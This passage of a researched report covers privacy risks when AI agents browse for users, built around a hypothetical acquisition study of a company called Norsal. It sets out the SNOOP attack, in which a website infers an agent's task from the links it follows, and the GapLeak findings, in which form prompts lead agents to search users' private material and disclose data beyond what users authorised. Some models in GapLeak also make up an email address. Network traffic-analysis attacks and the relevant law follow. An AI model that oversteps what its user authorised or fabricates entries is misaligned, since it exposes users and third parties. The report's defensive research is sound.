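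The court didn't give much weight to Amazon's evidence of harm either. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in these two laws, on these facts. It doesn't establish a right to browse without a label, and it leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court let the ruling stand on September 10.

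Ten days later, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Those conditions bind the shopper, not Meta, so Amazon was enforcing its contract with shoppers to stop conduct it blamed on Meta. Amazon also said Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that details users share go into secure storage, and that Muse can use them without seeing them.

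On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, The Next Web). The accusation could matter a great deal because the court had relied on the account of which computers communicate with which, and had left open whether different facts would change the result. At a hearing on November 20, the district judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

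The latest ruling became public on December 1. The judge trimmed Amazon's amended lawsuit against Perplexity but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. This means those claims are legally sufficient to proceed, but Amazon still has to prove them.

The case therefore hasn't settled whether an agent must identify itself. A label identifying the agent would add little to what Amazon knows about a signed-in shopper, since Amazon already has the shopper's account. It would mainly let Amazon refuse the agent. The label matters more for privacy on a site where the user hasn't signed in, because it may be the only thing that distinguishes an agent's visit from any other.

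### Reading the task from the agent's choices

A website can learn about an agent's task without knowing the platform or the user. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called SNOOP, in which a website offers the agent a choice of links and infers the task from the ones the agent follows. The site needs to see only its own visitors, whereas an internet provider might infer a task from the sequence of domains the agent visits.

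In one example, someone asks an agent why influenza can be more dangerous to children than COVID-19. While looking into the immune response, the agent follows a link to the attacker's site, which offers one page on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms. The agent opens the page on mechanisms. The site then offers a page on immune response and another on how the disease develops, and the agent opens the one on immune response. The attacker learns part of what the question is about from these two requests, without receiving the question itself.

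SNOOP automates this process:

1. A link on a page that the agent visits, such as "For additional references, see...", leads it to the attacker's site.
2. The site offers a few broad topics, each at its own address.
3. When the agent opens one, the site offers narrower topics within it. Subject databases and a language model supply the options.
4. If the agent doesn't choose, the site repeats the offer, goes back to a broader topic or returns to another part of the task.
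5. A language model then reconstructs the question from the links the agent followed.

One bit of information separates two possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number. An agent's choice among *k* links therefore reveals at most log₂ *k* bits, which is two bits for four links and four bits for sixteen. It reveals less if the attacker could have guessed the choice, or if the agent sometimes opens a link that doesn't match its task.

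Suppose that all *k* topics are equally likely, that the agent opens the matching link with probability *a*, and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the others. Then the choice carries

log₂ *k* + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))

bits. In tests with clearly different topics, Liang and colleagues identified the agent's real interest 93.8% of the time with four links and 50% with sixteen. By this formula, four links give the attacker about 1.57 bits and sixteen give only about 1.05. Offering more links at once can therefore teach the attacker less.

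A site can learn more by offering an agent several small choices in a row than by asking for the most specific topic immediately. Four rounds of four links create 256 possible paths, so the agent's path can reveal up to eight bits of information. In a test with four levels of detail, narrowing the topic step by step found the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 14% for asking immediately.

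Liang and colleagues tested six signals, including the number, order and timing of requests. The choice of link was the most reliable, and timing was the least, at 58.6%.

### How well SNOOP works

The main experiment used four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash). The agents worked on 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and on 378 dialogue turns in which 26 invented people asked for advice.

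The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the attacker's guesses that are right) and recall (the share of the true facts that the attacker finds). With precision *P* and recall *R*, the F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect score is 1.

SNOOP scored 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for the personal facts in the profiles of invented people. It needed about six rounds of links per question. It scored 0.93 on questions about finance, work and education, which were among the easiest to reconstruct, and 0.63 on questions about technology. The Norsal study would include both kinds of question.

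These scores exclude runs in which the agent never produced a readable series of choices, which happened in 6% of runs on the StackExchange questions and 17% on the dialogues. For Codex with GPT-5.5, Liang and colleagues also calculated scores that counted these failures as zero, and the results were still 0.81 and 0.80. When they replaced the agent's choices with random ones, the scores fell to 0.10 and 0.09. This is convincing evidence that the information came from the choices rather than from good guesses by the language model.

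The user would have little reason to suspect anything. During the attack, Codex's answers to the StackExchange questions were typically longer, but they still covered 87% of the concepts in the accepted answers, compared with 93% without the attack.

The attack's main weakness is that the attacker has to place the first link on a page that the agent visits. Liang and colleagues made this easy in their experiment by running the agents in advance to see which pages they opened early, then adding the link to 2,600 of those pages in a stored copy of the web. A real attacker who can edit only a few pages would catch far fewer agents. To build a profile over several tasks, the attacker also has to recognise the same user on each visit, which is hard when a platform sends all its users' requests from the same addresses.

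Norsal doesn't have this problem, because the agent visits its investor page anyway. It could add four links there, for customers, lenders, small shareholders and "parties considering a strategic transaction". An agent looking into buying the company would probably open the last one. If the request came from the battery maker's network address, Norsal would have a good idea of who was planning a bid, although it wouldn't know the price.

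### Why existing defences miss it

Four existing defences barely reduced SNOOP's accuracy, lowering no F1 score by more than 0.03. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model doesn't take it for instructions, Firewalls filters what goes into and out of tools, Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's goal, and Fides tracks where sensitive data may go. SNOOP does little that these defences are designed to stop, because the attacker's page contains no order to disobey the user, the request contains no secret, and opening a relevant link is what the user would want.

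Liang and colleagues propose a defence called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR). When the agent reaches a page, its software downloads everything the page links to, whatever the task is. The agent then chooses among the stored copies, and the site can't see which ones it chooses. If the agent needs anything else, the software mixes that request with others picked at random and shuffles the order.

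With this defence, both scores fell to 0.39. The attacker still found 91% of the concepts in the StackExchange questions, but it also made many more wrong guesses, so precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29. On Norsal's page, the agent would open all four links, so Norsal couldn't tell a bidder from a customer.

The defence requires more than four times as many page downloads and gives the model 10% to 30% more text to process. The extra downloads also go to more websites, so more site owners learn that somebody visited. An attacker who knows about the defence may be able to undo part of it, because if the same agent returns several times, pages related to its task should keep turning up while the random ones change.

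### Forms that ask for more

When an agent fills in a form, the site may receive information about the user directly, without having to infer it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose users had tried to limit what they shared. The user gave the agent a short summary with only the facts needed for a task. The agent could still reach more sensitive material that the user hadn't offered for the task, such as a calendar, medical documents or past orders.

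The website's form then required a fact that was missing from the summary. The agents often searched the other material for it and read many other facts in the process. The form also had optional fields, with friendly notes suggesting that more detail would save time later, and the agents often filled those in too. The pages contained no hidden text and no instruction to abandon the user's task.

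Cheong and colleagues tested three agent programs, with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. They report an average unauthorised disclosure of about 37%, which is the average of two scores for completed tasks, not the share of runs that leaked something. The first score (36.2%) measures how many kinds of the user's sensitive information the agent gave away and how sensitive they were. The second (38.6%) is the share of details about other people, such as relatives or travelling companions, that the agent entered in the form.

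Cheong and colleagues consider the missing fact the main cause of disclosure, but some of their results don't fit that pattern. In the job applications, three models made up an email address instead of searching for the real one, so they leaked nothing and failed the task. In the travel bookings, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. The friendly notes could also lead to disclosure when no fact was missing. When GPT 5.4 had all the ordinary documents for a product return, its score for disclosing the user's own information rose from zero on a plain form to 85.8% on a form with the notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on both.

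Explicit rules about which sources to use and which fields to leave blank reduced disclosure in most of the tasks, but the agents then completed only about 30% of them. A check just before submission worked better, in which a separate language model cleared any optional field that went beyond the user's summary. In a test with three models, the check cut the first score from 32.4% to 1.2% and the second from 43.9% to 1.4%, without lowering the completion rate.

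The check always lets required fields through, because clearing one would make the form fail. GPT 5.4 sometimes put sensitive details in those fields, and the site received them. The website's owner decides which fields are required. Suppose Norsal asked visitors for their employer and their reason for requesting the annual report. The check would probably clear an answer that mentioned an acquisition if the fields were optional, but it would let the same answer through if they were required.

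## DNS resolvers and network operators

A website's operator sees only the visits to that site, but the networks between an agent and the web carry the agent's traffic to every site. An internet provider that sees one computer contact a battery supplier, a patent office and a company registry within 70 seconds can make a good guess at the task without reading the pages.

The risk is greatest when the agent fetches pages from the user's own computer, but the size and timing of traffic to a hosted agent also reveal some information.

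### One visit to Norsal's annual report

Suppose the analyst's computer fetches the report itself:

1. The computer asks a DNS resolver, the service that turns domain names into network addresses, where to find norsal.example. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it asks other servers, ending with the name server for Norsal's domain. Traditional lookups travel unencrypted.
2. The computer contacts the address and sends a Client Hello, the message that opens an encrypted connection. It normally contains the name norsal.example in readable form, because many sites can share one server and the server has to know which one the visitor wants.
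3. The two sides agree on keys. The computer then requests /investors/annual-report-2025, and Norsal's server sends the report. On the way, the networks can see the size, direction and time of every packet, the small pieces in which data travels.

The size alone may be enough to identify the page. The report is about 2.5 megabytes, and anyone can download Norsal's public files to check whether any other file is about the same size.

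| Observer | What it sees of the visit under ordinary settings |
|---|---|
| DNS resolver | The name norsal.example, the time and the address that asked |
| Internet provider | The lookup, the server name, Norsal's network address, and the size and timing of the packets |
| Employer's firewall | The same as the provider, plus which office computer made the visit |
| VPN company | The same as the provider would otherwise see |

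The resolver often belongs to the internet provider or the employer, in which case one company holds two of these records. The provider also knows which customer pays for the connection. National law determines what the provider may do with that information.

An employer can see more than the table shows. If it has installed its own certificate on the staff's computers, its firewall can decrypt the traffic, read it and re-encrypt it. The employer can also keep logs on those computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding agents that employees run without permission, mentions Sysmon, a Windows logging tool that can record each DNS lookup and the program that made it. The battery maker's IT staff could tell from such a log that an agent, not the analyst's browser, had looked up Norsal. Most of them may not be supposed to know about the bid.

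A VPN sends all the computer's traffic through an encrypted connection to the VPN company, which forwards it. The internet provider then sees only when and how much the analyst uses the VPN. Norsal sees the VPN company's address instead of the battery maker's. The VPN company, instead of the internet provider, can now see every domain.

### Encrypted and oblivious DNS

Encrypted DNS, commonly DNS over HTTPS or DNS over TLS, protects the lookup on its way to the resolver. The resolver still has to read the domain to answer, so encryption doesn't hide the lookup from an internet provider that runs the resolver.

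If the analyst switches to an outside resolver, the provider can no longer read the lookup, but it can still read norsal.example in the Client Hello a moment later. Switching resolvers alone may therefore let another party see the domain without hiding it from the provider.

The major browsers support encrypted DNS. An agent that downloads pages with a small program instead of a browser usually relies on the operating system's DNS settings, so its lookups may be unencrypted.

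Oblivious DNS keeps the resolver from learning who is asking. The computer encrypts the lookup so that only the resolver can read it, and sends it through a proxy that another company runs. The proxy sees the analyst's network address but not the domain, and the resolver sees the domain but only the proxy's address. The two companies could still link the analyst to the domain by comparing their records. Apple uses oblivious DNS in iCloud Private Relay, a service for paying iCloud customers, but the method is much less common than ordinary encrypted DNS. Like ordinary encrypted DNS, it doesn't hide the server name in the Client Hello.

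### What Cloudflare's resolver keeps

Anyone who moves lookups to an outside resolver has to trust its logging policy. Cloudflare, which runs one of the best-known public resolvers, 1.1.1.1, updated its privacy pages on May 5, 2026, according to its *Privacy* page. According to *Public DNS Resolver*, the company deletes its resolver logs within 25 hours, except for limited samples used for statistics, which contain no full or shortened user addresses.

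An independent examination that Cloudflare published in April 2026 confirmed the company's promise not to sell or share users' personal data or use it to target advertisements. It also confirmed Cloudflare's promises to keep or use only what people ask, not information that identifies them, and to anonymise the sender's address and delete it within 25 hours.

Cloudflare's *Announcing the Results of the 1.1.1.1 Public DNS Resolver Privacy Examination*, from 2020, explains how the company anonymises IP addresses. Cloudflare removes the last of the four numbers in an older-style (IPv4) address and the last 80 of the 128 bits in a newer (IPv6) one. The battery maker's 198.51.100.24 would become 198.51.100, which 256 addresses share. This protects a household well, but it is weaker protection for a company that owns all 256. The remaining 48 bits of an IPv6 address can also point to a single organisation,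 because providers often assign a business all the addresses that share those bits. At the time, Cloudflare also let APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, query the anonymised logs for research.

To detect attacks, Cloudflare samples at most one in 2,000 of the packets that enter its network and keeps data about them longer, for up to 60 days. These records don't include the packets' content, and Cloudflare doesn't connect them to DNS queries. CyberInsider's *Independent audit confirms Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 resolver privacy claims* reports that Cloudflare disclosed this sampling as a caveat to the 2026 results.

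Google and Quad9 also run large public resolvers. They set their own policies, so Cloudflare's 25-hour limit doesn't apply to their users.

### Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name that encrypted DNS leaves exposed. It became an internet standard in early March 2026, as Ullrich (2026), in *Encrypted Client Hello*, noted that month. It works as follows:

1. Along with Norsal's network address, the resolver returns a public key for the server.
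2. The computer uses the key to encrypt a Client Hello that names norsal.example.
3. It puts the result inside an outer Client Hello that names a shared domain, such as cloudflare-ech.com.
4. The server decrypts the inner message and answers for Norsal.

The internet provider sees only the shared outer name. This helps only if the DNS lookup was also encrypted, because otherwise the provider has already read norsal.example in the lookup. Many sites must also share the outer name and the network address. If Norsal runs its website on its own server, the address identifies the company whatever the Client Hello contains.

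*The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, reports that 8.2% of 13.4 million domains offered ECH in February 2025, and that Cloudflare handled 99.99% of those. More than a million domains could share one of Cloudflare's outer names, but some independent sites had their own outer name, which does not hide the site's identity.

Between April and September 2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day, but these were a small share of all connections. Firefox recorded roughly 180 million real ECH handshakes a day, about 0.3% of the more than 60 billion in which the browser sent only a dummy version of the ECH data.

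Even a site that offers ECH may not use it for every connection. Hajda and colleagues loaded pages from 150,778 domains that offer ECH. The first connection hid the site's name in 97.3% of cases, but 8.9% of the sites exposed it at some point during the page load, often because a subdomain such as "www" or "cdn" lacked ECH. Nearly every page also contacted an outside service whose name was visible. An agent that downloads only the text makes fewer of these connections than one that runs a full browser.

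As of early 2026, OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs rely on, didn't support ECH, so an agent that fetched a page with a simple script often couldn't use ECH, though one that drove Chrome could.

*ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* (Ristić, 2026) argues that upgrading clients and servers won't be enough to make ECH effective. Some network operators also have reasons to resist it. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes ECH's effects on schools, companies and public networks that use server names to filter content and detect threats. An employer that manages the analyst's computer can switch ECH off in the browser. Russia blocks connections that show Cloudflare's outer name, according to Hajda and colleagues.

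### Reconstructing the question from the domains

Most agent traffic therefore still exposes site names. Jeong and colleagues tested how much of the user's question an observer can infer from them. Their observer only carries the traffic, as an internet provider does, and uses the domains, their order, the timing and the amount of data. The attack assumes that the user does not use encrypted DNS, ECH, or a VPN or other anonymising service against that observer.

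The attacker doesn't need anyone's real questions to prepare:

1. It runs its own questions through a research agent and records the domains the agent visits.
2. It removes known advertising and tracking domains, as well as packets smaller than 7 kilobytes.
3. It shows a language model five of these lists of domains, each with the question that produced it.
4. It adds the victim's list and asks the model to write the missing question.

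The questions came from three public collections that researchers use to test search engines: FedWeb 2013 (50 questions), Session 2014 (60) and Dynamic Domain 2016 (53). Jeong and colleagues set aside 20 questions from each for testing. GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per question, depending on the collection. In a separate experiment on users' personal traits, an agent called AutoGen averaged 144.

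GPT-4 then compared each reconstructed question with the original and gave four scores from 0 to 1. They measure whether the two questions have the same purpose, call for the same kind of source, mean the same thing and are about equally specific. GPT-4o did the reconstruction in all of these tests:

| Agent and questions | Purpose | Kind of source | Meaning | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher, Session 2014 | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.640 |
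| GPT Researcher, FedWeb 2013 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.540 | 0.695 |
| GPT Researcher, Dynamic Domain 2016 | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.430 | 0.545 |
| GPT Researcher with open models, Session 2014 | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.520 | 0.630 |
| AutoGen, Session 2014 | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.495 |

Jeong and colleagues summarise their result by saying that the attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. This figure matches the scores for purpose and kind of source in the first row. It is an average similarity score that a language model assigned, not the share of questions the attacker recovered.

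Vague answers can also score well. By Jeong and colleagues' standard, "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" is a successful reconstruction of a request to compare Italy's and Spain's visas for digital nomads. An attacker who could see only 2% of the domains, or one or two per question, still scored 0.345 for purpose. A simpler test, in which a language model rated how similar the original and reconstructed questions were, gave 0.415 for the first row.

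The best results come from cleaner data than an internet provider would have. For GPT Researcher, Jeong and colleagues took the domains from the agent's own log of visited pages. For AutoGen, they recorded the actual network requests, including those for advertisements and trackers, and the scores were much lower. AutoGen also browses differently, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

Timing did not consistently improve the results, so the domains seem to carry most of the information. This is a problem for the battery maker because the domain norsal.example names its target, which tells an attacker more than a visit to a travel site or an encyclopedia would. The provider could probably reconstruct something like "Research Norsal's ownership, finances and patents", but it could not learn the €300 million ceiling.

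### Personal traits and decoys

An observer who follows the same user for longer can also build a profile. Jeong and colleagues tested this with invented people, each with 32 traits such as age, religion and occupation. For each person, a language model wrote 21 to 35 questions, spread over seven sessions, that hinted at five of the traits. From the domains alone, the attacker inferred 12 to 14 of the 32 traits for most people, and at most 19, with a similarity score above 0.7. After three sessions, the number was usually between 6 and 10.

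These results probably overstate the danger to real users, because the test questions, unlike real ones, were written to reveal traits. Some of the best scores were also for traits that are easy to guess. The attacker scored 0.98 on whether someone had health insurance and 0.90 on whether they were a military veteran, but an observer might also score well by assuming that everyone was insured and nobody was a veteran.

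As a defence, Jeong and colleagues had the agent research decoy questions at the same time as the real one. They report that this made the attack 29% less effective on average, which matches the average fall across their six measures when the agent ran five decoys. The purpose score fell from 0.770 to 0.565, so the attacker still learned a good deal. The user also had to pay for six research tasks instead of one. Decoys that suggested a different kind of person lowered the median score for work-related traits by 24% but made no difference for habits and lifestyle.

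Similar investigations of five other battery suppliers would be useful decoys for the Norsal study. The internet provider would still see norsal.example, but it couldn't easily tell which supplier the battery maker wanted to buy.

Visiting fewer sites also helps. When Jeong and colleagues cut the number of domains the agent visited to a tenth, the purpose score fell to 0.610, and a language model still rated the agent's reports almost as highly as before. The agent can't skip Norsal's own site so easily, because it has the annual report.

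### Guessing a chat's topic from encrypted packets

If the analyst uses a hosted agent, the internet provider sees only the connection to the model host, not a visit to Norsal. *Whisper Leak*, an attack that two Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, extracts information from that connection.

Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption adds a roughly constant amount to each piece, so a longer piece makes a longer packet. An earlier attack used these lengths to guess the words of the answer. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) instead trained software to recognise the topic from the sequence of packet sizes and the pauses between them.

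The researchers tested one topic, whether money laundering is legal. For each of 28 models, they sent 100 versions of the question 100 times each, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. The software had to pick out the money-laundering conversations, including versions of the question that it hadn't seen in training.

The headline figure, "often >98%", is the area under the precision-recall curve, not the share of people's topics that the attacker identifies. False alarms lower precision, and missed conversations lower recall. Flagging more conversations raises recall but usually lowers precision, so the area summarises precision across all levels of recall, with 100% being perfect. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98%, but their results table shows only 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%.

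A spy would also face far more unrelated conversations than the test contained. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, precision is

*r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*)

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision while catching 5 to 20% of the target conversations. This requires the false-alarm rate *f* to be practically zero, and their test was too small to establish that. The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. A single false alarm among them would cut the projected precision at 10% recall from 100% to 2.3%, which is the figure for four of the other models. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting these projections conservatively.

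McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some providers declined or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of the answer. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this padding lowered the area under the curve only from 97.5% to 92.9%. They nevertheless think exploiting the remaining risk is probably impractical with current techniques. Their main results all predate the fixes and concern models that are now old.

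The attack can identify only topics that the attacker has trained it on. A provider could train it on questions about buying battery companies, but the provider would first have to suspect such a purchase.

Later work covers more topics at once. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted encrypted conversations into six categories, such as mathematics and summarising, with 76.7% accuracy. They also identified, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on. In both tests, the attacker knew the possible categories in advance and knew where each interaction began and ended. The six categories contained only 60 different prompts, each repeated many times, so the first result may not hold for the variety of things people ask.

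### Recognising which agent someone uses

Hosted agents also work differently from one another. One searches the web and then summarises, while another draws an image and sends a large file. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built an attack called AgentPrint that uses these differences to tell which agent a person is talking to. The agents were GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up by people for special purposes.

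AgentPrint divides a connection into short time slices, counts the packets and the data in each, and feeds these counts to a neural network. It told 50 agents apart with an F1 score of 0.866 when users could choose only from those 50. When users could also choose agents that the attacker hadn't studied, typical scores stayed above 0.80. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a person uses one agent at a time and that the attacker can separate the agent's traffic from other browsing.

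Knowing which agent someone uses can be enough to reveal something private. Regular use of an agent for medical diagnosis, for example, suggests that the user is a doctor or a patient. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used most, choosing among 12 broad groups. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, the right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Across all occupations, it was among the top three 58.9% of the time.

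For 49 real people it was 69.1%. Zhang and colleagues worked from these people's stated preferences among agents, not their intercepted traffic, so the result supports the link between agents and occupations but doesn't show that anyone identified a real person's job by eavesdropping.

The provider wouldn't learn from AgentPrint that the analyst is interested in Norsal. But if the analyst used an agent built for valuing companies, the provider might learn that the battery maker is considering an acquisition.

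Agents may not be unusually easy to recognise from their traffic. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) compared agent traffic with that of microservices, the small programs that together make up a large online service. The same method scored 0.66 at identifying which of nine task types an agent was performing and 0.92 at identifying which of nine services the traffic came from.

### Does running an agent locally keep research private?

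People who run an agent on their own computer to keep their research private make several assumptions, some more reliable than others.

An agent's conversation stays on the user's computer only if the model runs there too. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of agents running on the user's side, including Claude Code connected to a DeepSeek model hosted elsewhere. When Claude Code searched the web, it passed the search to the model's host, so most of the traffic went there. When it visited pages, it also produced DNS lookups and downloads from the websites.

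Running the model in-house also takes its calls off the internet, where their traffic pattern can reveal what kind of task the agent is doing. Li and colleagues tested 13 methods that use traffic patterns to distinguish five kinds of task, with network addresses hidden. The best was right 72.7% of the time. Eight of the methods were more accurate on average with only the model calls than with all the traffic. Without the model calls, they were still right between 39% and 63% of the time.

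Jeong and colleagues found that using a local model does little to reduce what an agent's browsing reveals. When they replaced GPT-4 with open models, GPT Researcher's scores on the Session 2014 questions hardly changed, because the agent still had to visit dozens of sites.

HTTPS alone doesn't hide the domains an agent visits, though users may assume it does. Hiding them also requires encrypted DNS and Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), and most sites didn't support ECH when measured in 2025.

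Even without the question, a list of domains usually reveals the general subject, and in the Norsal study it reveals the target. It doesn't reveal the price ceiling, which is the most valuable secret, so that secret is safer with a fully local agent than with a hosted one. The battery maker's interest in Norsal is less safe, because the battery maker's own provider can see it, and so can Norsal if it recognises the visitor's address.

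Jeong and colleagues conclude that network-level protection, such as a VPN or an anonymity system, is the only robust safeguard, but they also list VPN companies among the possible attackers. If a battery maker runs its model in-house and sends the agent's traffic through a VPN, it hides the domains the agent visits from its internet provider and its own IP address from Norsal. The VPN company can still see every domain and which customer is visiting it.

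## What the law lets observers do

A contract binds only those who sign it. When the analyst asks ChatGPT about Norsal, OpenAI has a contract with the search vendor, but the analyst isn't a party to it and usually can't enforce it. Norsal's directors have no contract with anyone involved, although an agent may well search for them by name. OpenAI could sue the vendor for misusing the queries, but it may never find out about the misuse.

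Statutes give some rights to people who have signed no contract, but courts have rarely applied these statutes to an agent's traffic. The appeals court's ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity is an exception. Most other rulings concern people's own searches, chats or phone locations and apply to agents only by analogy.

### When a query or log line is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable living people. A query that names one of Norsal's directors is personal data about that director, whoever sent it. The query "Norsal debt main shareholders" names nobody, so it is personal data only if someone can link it to a person, such as the analyst.

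In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained when a network address counts as personal data. Patrick Breyer had objected to German federal government websites storing visitors' addresses. The website operator could not identify a visitor from the address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court held that the address was personal data if the operator had a reasonably likely way to identify the visitor, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. It would not be personal data if identifying the visitor was illegal or took a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

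If the analyst runs an agent at home, the line it leaves in Norsal's log is probably personal data by this test. This is less clear for a line from a platform's shared server, because the platform may not have recorded which customer caused the visit. The GDPR doesn't protect companies, so the battery maker's office IP address isn't personal data unless Norsal can also work out which employee was using it.

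In September 2025 the Court considered data with the names removed, in a case summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). After the resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on possible compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, which means that codes replaced the names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The Court decided three points:

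1. A comment that expresses someone's opinion is information about that person. Nobody has to examine its content, purpose or effects to establish this.
2. Pseudonymised data can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people, and not for a recipient that can't.
3. The SRB's duty to tell people about recipients depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments. Deloitte's position made no difference.

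The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls the result a relative approach because the same text can be personal data when one company holds it but not when another does.

If ChatGPT sends a vendor the query about Norsal's debt without the analyst's name, the query can be personal data for OpenAI but not for the vendor. This supports Brave's and Exa's view that the queries they receive aren't personal data, but only with regard to the person searching. OpenAI would still have to tell the analyst what kinds of companies receive the data.

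The Court's point about opinions applies more clearly to chats than to searches. "We could pay up to €300 million for Norsal" expresses what the analyst thinks, but a model wrote the query about debt. A court would probably have to look at the query's content, purpose and effects before deciding that it was about the analyst. The GDPR covers an agent's traffic like any other data, but neither ruling involved an AI system, so we can only predict by analogy how a court would classify a particular query.

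### When the vendor is a controller

A processor must follow its customer's instructions, get the customer's permission before bringing in other companies, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If it uses queries for its own purposes, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, whatever the contract calls it.

Microsoft is a controller for queries to Bing. A controller needs its own legal basis to process personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. It may keep the data only as long as its purpose requires, and it has to answer people who ask to see or erase their data.

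A vendor that acts as a controller is usually worse for the battery maker, because the battery maker can't order it to delete anything. The battery maker also needs its own legal basis for giving a director's name to another controller.

The director can be better off if the vendor is a controller. If the agent searched for the director's name and "bankruptcy", the director could demand a copy or erasure of that data directly from the vendor, and could claim compensation from it for unlawful use. If the vendor were a processor, the director would normally have to approach the battery maker, which is unlikely to want to discuss its research.

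But the director first has to know about the search. Controllers that obtain personal data indirectly must normally inform the person within a month, but they are exempt under the GDPR if this would take disproportionate effort. A vendor that answers millions of queries would almost certainly rely on that exemption. A vendor that can't identify its users also doesn't have to collect more data just to answer their requests, so the analyst might ask for a copy of the three Norsal searches and get nothing.

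### European rules for network operators

EU countries have separate laws for companies that carry communications, based on the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. An internet provider may monitor or store communications and their traffic data without the user's consent only as far as it needs to carry them or the law authorises it. It must erase or anonymise traffic data once it no longer needs the data for transmission, but it may keep what it needs for billing and, with consent, use the data for marketing. National laws can require providers to retain some data for the police, within limits the Court of Justice has set.

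The Directive also protects subscribers that are companies. Norsal's domain name in the battery maker's traffic may not relate to an identifiable person, in which case the GDPR wouldn't cover it, but the battery maker's internet provider still can't freely store or sell the record of that connection.

These rules apply whether a person or a program opened the connection, so they should cover an agent's traffic directly. But they don't cover every observer on the route. The battery maker's office firewall belongs to a private network, and Norsal receives the traffic rather than carrying it. An independent DNS resolver is harder to classify, because it answers lookups but doesn't carry the traffic that follows.

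Another rule in the Directive requires a website to get the user's consent before it stores or reads information on their device, unless the service needs to do so. This is why websites show cookie banners. If a local agent clicks "Accept all" to get to Norsal's annual report, the analyst probably hasn't given informed consent.

### The Stored Communications Act

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers two kinds of company. An electronic communication service lets users send and receive messages, as an email provider does, and a remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) prohibits both from knowingly divulging the contents of communications, with some exceptions. The Act is much more permissive about other records:

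| Type of data | Disclosure to a private party | Disclosure to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Contents, such as the words of a prompt | Prohibited unless an exception applies, such as consent | Usually requires a warrant |
| Other records, such as account details and times | Allowed | Usually requires a subpoena or court order, depending on the record |

A company covered by this Act could therefore tell a data broker that the battery maker's account had made three searches within a minute, but not what was searched for. The company's contract or a state privacy law might prohibit that disclosure too.

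The government has less access to these records than a data broker does. In a letter in a Minnesota federal court file, Google (2026) declined an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge. Google explained that an agency can use such a subpoena to obtain basic subscriber details only if a statute authorises it. The statute in question concerned imports of prohibited goods, and Google said it didn't have enough information to evaluate the subpoena's legal basis.

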